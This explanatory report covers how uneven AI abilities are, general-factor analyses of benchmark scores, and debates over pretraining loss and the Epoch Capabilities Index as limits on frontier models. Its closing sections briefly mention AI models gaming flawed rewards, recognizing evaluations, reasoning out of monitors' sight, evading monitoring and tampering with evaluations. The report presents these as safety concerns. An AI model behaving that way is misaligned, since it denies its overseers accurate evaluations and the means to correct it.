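Gans compares this to a bridge whose planks alternately span 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge, so the average span under someone crossing it is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. When the points are scattered at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap. Users therefore run into a model's weaknesses more often than they would expect from a simple count of the gaps.

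A better model knows more points. Doubling the number of supports shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer spans still make up 80% of the bridge. Gans proves that in the random version, gap lengths vary by the same amount relative to their average, however many points the model knows. In this sense, scaling up an AI makes it more reliable but no less jagged.

An AI could become superhuman at virtually all tasks even if its relative jaggedness never changed. Suppose that it beats people at any task in a gap shorter than some length *L*, and that it knows an average of *k* points per length *L*. By Gans's formula, the share of tasks in longer gaps, where it may still lag behind people, is (1 + *k*)e^(−*k*). This share falls from 74% when *k* is 1 to 41% when *k* is 2, 9% when *k* is 4 and 0.3% when *k* is 8.

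This result depends on knowledge growing at the same rate everywhere. Gans notes that real coverage varies between regions, which could leave some kinds of task difficult even for very large models.

### Uneven training pressure

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) look for the cause of unevenness in training instead. A single adjustment to a network's connections may improve one ability a lot and another hardly at all. They measure each ability's share of the total effect, so the shares always add up to 100%.

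An ability that the training objective barely rewards tends to improve slowly. If long-term planning accounts for 1% of the objective, and training on the other 99% does nothing for planning, then planning improves about a hundredth as fast as it would if it were the whole objective. Training one ability can also improve others or interfere with them.

Shu and Wei's assumptions do not guarantee their central theorem, that uneven training pressure must produce uneven gains, apart from a small error term. Suppose training puts one unit of pressure on an ability that gains two points per unit, and two units on an ability that gains one point per unit. Both abilities gain two points despite the uneven pressure. The conclusion would follow if all abilities responded equally to pressure, but real abilities probably do not.

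Shu and Wei report no experiments, but the theory makes testable predictions. Uneven pressure early in training should predict later jaggedness better than model size does, and adding a training objective for a neglected ability should restore that ability. Making a model larger without broadening its objective should leave its abilities uneven. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* reports similarly shaped profiles, which fit the last prediction but could have other causes, such as similar training data.

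### A controlled experiment with two layers

Such theories are hard to test on large models because nobody knows exactly which intermediate steps a task requires. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) avoids this problem by building a small game with two known layers.

In each round, a network sees four weights, each placed in one of five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot. The upper layer uses only the total in slot 1, which counts as low, neutral or high. A high total switches a hidden mode on, a low total switches it off, and a neutral total leaves it as it was. When the mode is off, the total in slot 1 in the next round has a 50% chance of being low and a 25% chance of being high. When it is on, these chances are reversed.

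Tsiokos trained networks of about 40,000 parameters to predict those odds, without telling them to calculate the totals. A probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity, then tested what they had learned about the lower layer. It read the slot 1 total correctly on 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37% before training. For the other four slots, whose totals were not needed for the prediction, its accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. In a different version of the game that needed all five totals, the probe read each of them correctly on 88–95% of boards.

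The networks' average error was less than a thirtieth of the limit that Tsiokos had set for passing. But on some specially constructed histories, their predicted odds were wrong by about 25 percentage points, as much as if they had mistaken the mode completely. Tsiokos then checked three later networks on all 24,435 possible boards, and they misread 58, 328 and 87 of them. Nearly all of the misread boards had a slot 1 total close to a cutoff between two categories.

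Further experiments changed one factor at a time:

- **Connection.** Some networks also learned to output the totals, but did not use this output for their predictions. Connecting the two cut misreadings by a factor of between 1.3 and 17.
- **Format.** Networks that received the exact totals as separate on-off signals misread 0, 0 and 2 boards. With the same totals as ordinary numbers, they misread 317, 121 and 10.
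- **Further training.** Tsiokos took networks that added up the weights correctly in all 1,555 test cases and trained them on the prediction task. After a single update with the standard training method, they were right in only 393, 5 and 518 cases. When Tsiokos blocked the prediction task from changing the part that did the adding, it stayed perfect.

The first two of these results are hard to explain by gaps in knowledge alone, because the compared networks had the same training data. The probe results fit Shu and Wei's general idea that a network learns what its objective rewards. However, even networks that received the exact totals often failed some tests, and Tsiokos could not explain 19 of the 42 serious errors examined in detail. The experiment used one artificial game and three networks per condition, so it shows that these causes can produce jaggedness but does not show how much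 they contribute to it in a large language model.

None of the three explanations accounts well for GPT-5's most extreme weakness, its score of zero on storing new memories. A network whose connections stop changing when training ends cannot store new memories in them, however much it knows and however evenly its developers trained it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the connections during use. If that worked, a single design change could remove a weakness that remained after years of scaling.

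## Whether AI abilities rise together

The jaggedness index describes one system at a time. To judge whether AI will pass people in a few fields first or in most fields together, we also need to know how abilities vary across systems. If the models that are best at mathematics also tend to be best at programming and biology, progress in one field suggests progress in the others. Psychologists have studied the same question in people for over a century, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods.

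### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The usual measure of this tendency is the correlation coefficient, *r*. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, 0 when neither helps to predict the other, and −1 when one always falls in proportion as the other rises. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

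Spearman attributed the pattern to a single general intelligence, *g*. In statistics, a general factor is a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. In people it accounts for 40–50% of the variation, and researchers have found similar factors in orangutans, dogs and deer.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes this statistical regularity from the theory that one real ability causes it. The regularity can arise without such an ability. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Two tests will share 36 abilities on average, which gives a correlation of 36/60, or 0.6, even though nothing in the mind corresponds to the general factor. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made an argument of this kind against Spearman in 1916.

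### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis is a common way to look for a general factor. It starts from a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and has three steps:

1. Standardise each test by subtracting the models' average score and dividing by their standard deviation. Every test then has an average of 0 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1.
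2. Find the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so large weights cannot inflate the result. This sum is the first principal component.
3. Among the weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first, find the one on which the models differ most. Repeat until there are as many components as tests.

The variance of each component is its eigenvalue. With five tests, the eigenvalues add up to 5, because each test contributes a variance of 1. If the tests were unrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 and each component would account for 20% of the variation. If they were perfectly correlated, the first eigenvalue would be 5 and the rest 0.

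Krakauer applied the method to 19 language models with scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The eigenvalues were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, which add up to 5.03 instead of 5, a negligible discrepancy. The first component accounts for 4.50/5, or 90%, of the variation. Its five weights are all between 0.44 and 0.46, so it is almost a plain average of the standardised scores.

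The eigenvalues also give an effective number of dimensions, which would be 1 for perfectly correlated tests and 5 for unrelated ones:

*d* = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of their squares) = 5.03² / (4.50² + 0.35² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.03²) = 25.30 / 20.39 ≈ 1.2

In other words, five tests of apparently different skills separated these models little better than one test would have done.

### How large the factor is in AI

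Larger studies have also found a dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models from a public leaderboard, most of them far weaker than today's. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores from July 2026 for 96 configurations, each consisting of one model at one reasoning setting.

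| Study | Models | Tests | Variation on the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are not exactly comparable, because some of the studies used factor analysis, which excludes the variation unique to each test. All four percentages are well above the human figure of 40–50%.

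The figure is lower when the tests are more varied. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, analysed the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. The tests included questions about videos, simulated office work and a factory-building computer game, and the first component accounted for only about half of the variation. Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, which could also have affected the result.

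The number of further factors researchers find depends partly on their rule for counting them. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60. Parallel analysis, a strict rule, keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random numbers would usually produce in a table of the same size. In Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so only one factor passed.

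### What the general factor leaves out

A factor that fails this test may still be real but too small to detect. Epoch AI found a second component of borderline significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at office work and using a computer but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI nicknamed the component "Claudiness".

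Later results fit this pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared each Claude model's results in those fields with its general score. The advantage in software engineering persisted in recent models, but the weakness in mathematics had shrunk to less than one point on the index in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) represented each model's ability by a single number, which they accept is a simplification. Claude models did better than this number predicted on a software test and worse on a test with images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

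*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared several possible structures, using more than 4,000 models' answers to questions from six benchmarks. In the table below, a lower misfit means the structure better reproduces the correlations between questions. The prediction score, calculated on answers withheld from the analysis, is the chance that the structure rates a random correct answer as more likely to be correct than a random wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

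| Structure | Misfit | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability that acts through six benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six related abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus six unrelated ones (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus six related ones (correlated bifactor) | 0.04 | 0.77 |

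The correlated bifactor structure fits the data best but predicts withheld answers much worse than the simpler bifactor structure, a sign that it partly fits noise. Hardy and colleagues therefore prefer the simpler structure, in which a model's score reflects a general ability and something specific to each benchmark. The specific parts can move in opposite directions. Models tuned to follow instructions did better on the part specific to an instruction-following test and worse on the part specific to a test of "soft reasoning".

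Zhu asked whether four benchmarks of paid or office-like work measure something that academic tests miss, and specified four hypotheses before the analysis.

| Hypothesis | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One factor dominates | More than 50% of the variation that tests share | Met: 74.5% |
| 2a. The factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of its variation | Met: about 50% |
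| 2b. Removing the effect of date weakens it | Its share falls by at least 15 percentage points | Narrowly missed: 14.9 |
| 3. Work benchmarks form their own factor | The factor passes parallel analysis | Failed |
| 4. Several factors predict work scores better than one average | A reliable gain overall, and on most of the four benchmarks | Met, with linear methods |

The near miss on 2b means little, because the uncertainty range for the 14.9 points was −5.3 to 32.7. The contrast between the last two hypotheses is more informative. The work benchmarks did not form a separate factor, but three factors predicted scores on a withheld work benchmark slightly better than a single average did, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%. This advantage disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. Where the advantage did appear, it was just as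 large for the academic benchmarks, so the extra information in the three factors is not specific to paid work.

Krakauer goes further and argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. After the first component was subtracted from the five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, and the average of all 10 was −0.24. But the subtraction itself forces the average to be close to this value. The first component is nearly a plain average, so each model's five remainders add up to about zero, and a high remainder on one test must be offset by low ones on others. If five remainders have equal variance and add up to exactly zero, their average correlation must be −1/4. Still, competition mathematics and graduate science stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and programming, so the models may differ slightly in whether they are better at hard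 reasoning or at routine procedures.

### Other reasons why scores move together

Unlike people who take mental tests, AI models are released in yearly versions, each designed to beat the last. This and other features of the AI data can produce a general factor or change its size.

Newer models are better at nearly everything, which creates correlations between unrelated skills. Suppose two models released in one year score 20 and 30 on mathematics and 30 and 20 on law. Two models released a year later score 70 and 80 on mathematics and 80 and 70 on law. Within each year, the model with the higher mathematics score has the lower law score, so the correlation is −1. Across all four models, the correlation is +0.92.

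To test how much release date explains, Zhu and Krakauer both subtracted the score that a model's release date would predict from its actual score. The first factor's share of the variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6% in Zhu's data, and the first component's fell from 90% to 77% in Krakauer's. All of Krakauer's correlations stayed positive. Release date therefore explains part of the factor but far from all of it.

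Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is often a stand-in for a model's number of parameters, which has no close human equivalent. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the effect of size from a set of tests, their average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The lower figure is close to the human average.

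Most language models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a developer who gathers more or cleaner text may improve a model's history, law and biology at once, even if these subjects have no ability in common. Hardy and colleagues point out that many models on their leaderboard are modified versions of a few originals, so 4,000 models provide much less evidence than 4,000 independent ones would. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates from their 3,862 models, which left 591. They got very similar results from two larger samples, so duplication probably does not explain their factor.

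Developers influence both the tests and the models that appear in the data. They train with well-known benchmarks in mind, and Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that did well in internal testing. Gaps in the data also narrow the range of tests. Zhu excluded the only test with images from the main analysis because including it would have left at most 66 of the 96 configurations. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and that AI may need a different set. A factor drawn from text questions about mathematics, science and code is weak evidence about negotiation or long-term memory.

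Saturated tests usually make the general factor look weaker. Once most models score above 90%, the differences between them are small, and chance accounts for a larger share of those differences. Suppose five tests measure the same ability, models' true levels have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each test adds random error with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between any two tests is 15² / (15² + 5²) = 0.9, and the first principal component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.9)/5 = 92% of the variation. If the spread of true levels halves to 7.5 points, the correlation drops to 0.69 and the first component's share to 75%, even though the tests still measure only one ability.

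These confounds matter less if we only want to know whether AI will improve in many fields at about the same time, because the fact that newer models are better at everything is then part of the answer. To know whether the pattern will continue, we need to know its cause. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so developers who improve it improve everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in a contingent world a skill that nobody paid to train could stay far behind.

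Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become equally good at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they have not seen in training. Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar with adapted psychological tests. The ten models' combined scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, but their scores on visual pattern puzzles correlated at only 0.09. With ten models, the true correlation for the puzzles could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the puzzle result does not settle the question.

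### Whether the factor weakened after 2024

The title of Krakauer's paper refers to a rise and fall of the general factor. The paper divides models into four periods and analyses each period separately, using four of the benchmarks (all except GPQA Diamond). The last period begins with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Period | Models | First component |
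|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is not reliable evidence that AI is becoming more specialised, because the last figure comes from only four models. Once each test's average is subtracted, the fourth model's scores follow from the other three, so at most three of the four eigenvalues can be above zero. If four models had random scores on four tests, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average. A result of 64% is therefore consistent with a weakened general factor, no general factor, or a strong one that happened not to appear in this sample.

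Krakauer acknowledges in the appendix that parallel analysis cannot be applied to the last period, and calls the apparent second factor a "descriptive observation". No second factor passed parallel analysis in any of the larger groups.

A smaller fall has somewhat better support. Across all five benchmarks, the first component fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes this to real differences in design, reasoning that models released within six months of each other should show little improvement over time. But the second period lasted 13 months, so newer models had more time to raise all the scores together. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods. If this left the models closer together near the top of the tests, it could explain much of the fall, as in the saturation example. Zhu's figure of 79.4% for models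 available in July 2026 is also hard to reconcile with a collapse, though Zhu used different tests.

### Correlation and level

A general factor describes how scores in different fields move together across models. It could be equally strong whether the models were far above people, far below them, or above in some fields and below in others. Even a perfect general factor would therefore not show that AI reaches human level in every field at the same time.

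Three hypothetical models, released a year apart, make the difference clear. A human expert scores 60 on both tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Year 2 | 70 | 16 |
| Year 3 | 100 | 22 |
| Human expert | 60 | 60 |

The correlation is exactly 1, because the negotiation score is always a fifth of the mathematics score plus 2. The first component therefore accounts for 100% of the variation, and the effective number of dimensions is 1. But the models pass the expert at mathematics during the first year and are still far behind at negotiation in year 3. If both trends continue, they will reach the expert's level at negotiation in year 10, nearly eight years after mathematics.

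Principal component analysis misses this gap because it first standardises the scores, which compares the models only with each other. In the example, the human score of 60 is not used, and both columns become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the tests look identical.

The human results in Haznitrama and colleagues' study show how large such gaps can be. One task was to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes that could not contain one. In the harder version with images, 11 people working from memory averaged 0.88 out of 1, while several models scored near zero even with a full record of their earlier moves. On the text versions of the tests, the best models matched or beat people. Scores on these tests correlated highly with scores on standard benchmarks, but some models could still be superhuman on one version of a task and fail almost completely at another.

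Ilić and Gignac point out that people of low ability show the same pattern of correlations as people of high ability, so general intelligence in the psychologist's sense is a pattern across a population rather than a level that someone reaches. A general factor exists only where several systems differ, so a single superintelligence would not have one by itself, though a collection of very weak AI models could have a strong one.

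The correlations are still useful for forecasting. In the example, someone who knew the models' past scores and the expert's level could have used progress in mathematics alone to predict when the models would reach that level in negotiation. If the two abilities had been unrelated, progress in mathematics would not have helped. A strong general factor therefore makes the abilities it covers less likely to develop in isolation, as Go did in AlphaGo. The time between one ability crossing the human level and another doing so depends on how far below that level each starts and how fast each approaches it.

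## Pretraining loss and capability indices as a boundary

If most AI abilities rise together, a single number could measure overall AI progress, and developers could agree not to pass a certain value until they understand the risks better. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed such limits based on pretraining loss, a model's average error when predicting the next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) in text it has not seen. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that loss misses much of what makes models capable, and suggested other measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

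### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. If it gave a probability of *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The loss is 0 if the model was certain and right, 0.69 if it gave the token an even chance, and 2.30 if it gave the token one chance in ten. Cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over all the tokens in the text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that average, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

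Suppose two models read the line "return total / count" in a computer program.

| Token | Model A's *p* | Loss | Model B's *p* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| total | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| / | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| count | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| **Average loss** | | **0.86** | | **0.56** |
| **Perplexity** | | **2.36** | | **1.74** |

On average, Model A is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.36 equally likely tokens. Model B predicts the text better, so it would also compress it better, because an efficient code uses shorter symbols for likelier tokens. The ideal code uses log₂(1/*p*) bits for a token with probability *p*, so the line takes about 5.0 bits with Model A's probabilities and 3.2 with Model B's.

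### OpenAI's figures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code that the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
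|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

These differences are small per token but add up over a text. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage a probability about three million times (*e*¹⁵) higher than a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

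Pachocki argues that pretraining creates most of a model's abilities and that later training and prompting mainly draw them out. Pretraining loss also stays useful for longer than any benchmark. Giving GPT-2 most modern tests would make little sense, and models had largely saturated the tests of GPT-2's time by around GPT-4. The choice of text for measuring loss still matters, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from different material, and how well they predict code is a poor guide to their general ability.

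The strongest evidence for a boundary comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, which began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki thinks a similar jump could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. AI would then speed up the fall in loss.

The jump does not show that anything special happens at 0.76. Companies train their largest models one at a time, so the loss falls in steps. If the previous model was at 0.82, the ability could have appeared at any loss between 0.82 and 0.76, or gradually over that interval. OpenAI may also have improved the later stages of training between the two models.

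Pachocki accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and does not know what will appear at 0.68 to 0.70. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities, and nobody has evidence that superintelligence begins there.

### What loss leaves out

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity is hard to compare across companies, it does not correspond to any task people care about, it does not capture advances made outside pretraining, and its lowest achievable value is unknown.

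Comparing losses across companies is hard partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 100 tokens and has a loss of 0.91 per token, or 91 in total. If another company's model splits the passage into 90 tokens and has the same total loss, its loss per token is 1.01, although it predicts the passage equally well. In a review of the proposal, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's own figures may not account for GPT-4o splitting text differently from GPT-4.

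Developers can avoid this problem by dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes, but they still need to use the same text. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make this comparison because it splits text the same way as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test. Companies that keep their code secret from each other can't all make such comparisons.

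The missing connection to tasks matters because loss and abilities could improve together without being closely linked. As Mowshowitz points out, nearly everything about AI improves over time, so a correlation between lower loss and better performance in mathematics is unsurprising.

Pretraining loss does not capture later advances. In OpenAI's own figures, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of the progress came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason at length before answering. In January 2025, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new laws assumed larger-scale pretraining was the way to more capable AI, at a time when companies were turning to this kind of reasoning.

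Loss has a floor because even a perfect model could not predict every token. A programmer may name a variable "total" rather than "sum" for no reason visible in the earlier text. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes 31% of the avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.65, the same step removes 73%. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so equal reductions in loss may not bring equal gains in ability.

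### Limits relative to people

Pachocki proposed that developers commit to a first limit, based on perplexity and other measures, and cross it only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, put this idea in terms of superintelligence, proposing limits on how smart it becomes relative to people. They argued that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if it is perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

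Altman and Brockman called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted to use it alongside other evaluations. The analogy is weak in one respect, because an IQ score compares a person with other people, while a perplexity of 2.1 measures only how well a model predicts the text. Applying a limit "relative to people" would therefore also require knowing people's perplexity.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

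The ECI measures what a finished model can do, rather than its loss. It is based on the method of Ho and colleagues, who wanted to compare models that had been tested on different benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method resembles item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams.

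For each model and benchmark, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

- *C* is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, the set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, while WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. For a model with an ECI of 150, the prediction for ARC-AGI is

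1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) = 1 / (1 + 0.38) = 72%

The same calculation gives 59% for WeirdML.

| ECI | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 162.5 | 97% | 80% |
| 175 | 99.8% | 91% |

ARC-AGI separates models with an ECI near 145 very well but barely distinguishes an ECI of 162.5 from one of 175. The index can therefore continue past the saturation of any one benchmark, but only if researchers keep adding harder ones. When nearly every model fails a new benchmark, researchers can't tell from the results how much more capable a model would need to be to pass it. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests.

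The equation also leaves the scale partly undetermined, because it depends only on the difference between *C* and *D*. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would not change any prediction, nor would doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's public version instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Epoch AI warns that a single ECI value means nothing by itself and says the scale has no maximum.

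In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry changed how the index estimates these quantities, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports. The original method estimated the single set of values that best fitted the scores. The new method is Bayesian, so it calculates a range of plausible values for each model and benchmark. Epoch AI now publishes the average of each model's range, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the method's assumptions hold.

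The Bayesian version also lets some benchmarks be noisier than others, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. It keeps the same equation and sets the same two models at 130 and 150. Because those two values are fixed, the uncertainty interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

### Where the leading models stand

The scores below use data from September 1, 2026, before the Bayesian revision. They come from Epoch AI's analysis of how fast the most capable models are improving.

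| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

The intervals of the last four models overlap so much that their order means little. The growth over time is much clearer. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Extending the faster trend gives a score of about 169 for early December 2026, with a 90% range of 165 to 175.

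By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the ECI. Epoch AI tested them and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A model could therefore have the highest ECI score and still fall short of human staff at one organisation's ordinary work.

Unlike with a simple average, a chess engine cannot get a high ECI through one enormous score, because every benchmark score is between 0 and 100%. A highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is excellent in its own field. But a high ECI does not rule out a serious weakness, especially in an ability that few benchmarks test.

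Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. These indices can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for an AI, but not whether it is better than people.

### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed OpenAI's openness. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but does not consider it a good enough basis for a limit.

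The main reason is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The Chinese technology news site ITHome (IT之家) reported Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

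A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, Anthropic's index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. However, Kaplan's argument does not depend on the private benchmarks, because Epoch AI's public index ranks the four OpenAI models in the same order, with GPT-4.5 at 137.6 and o3 at 147.1.

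The example is strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measures and named the omission of reasoning as a weakness. A rule that stopped models with either a low loss or a high ECI could have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much weight to give loss.

Kaplan also argues that a loss limit would be easy to game, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. For example, a developer near the limit could exclude text resembling the test from pretraining and add it later. The ECI can also be gamed. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks, and a limit would give them a reason to make models do badly.

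A further objection is that developers who could not lower their loss any further would probably rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a flawed reward can directly teach a model to maximize its score or pursue goals its developers did not intend. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pretraining behaved slightly better, with misalignment scores (lower is better) of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. These results support the objection only weakly, because more capable models are also more likely to recognize when they are being tested.

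Instead of a single threshold for loss, Kaplan recommends a combination of measures:

- benchmarks of finished models, such as the ECI
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- tracking how much AI speeds up AI research
- outside auditors who work inside the companies
- a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successors

Kaplan agrees with OpenAI that monitoring is getting harder, because models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down. But Kaplan expects that separate monitoring models can still help catch specific acts, such as tampering with an evaluation, if developers make those monitoring models more capable too.

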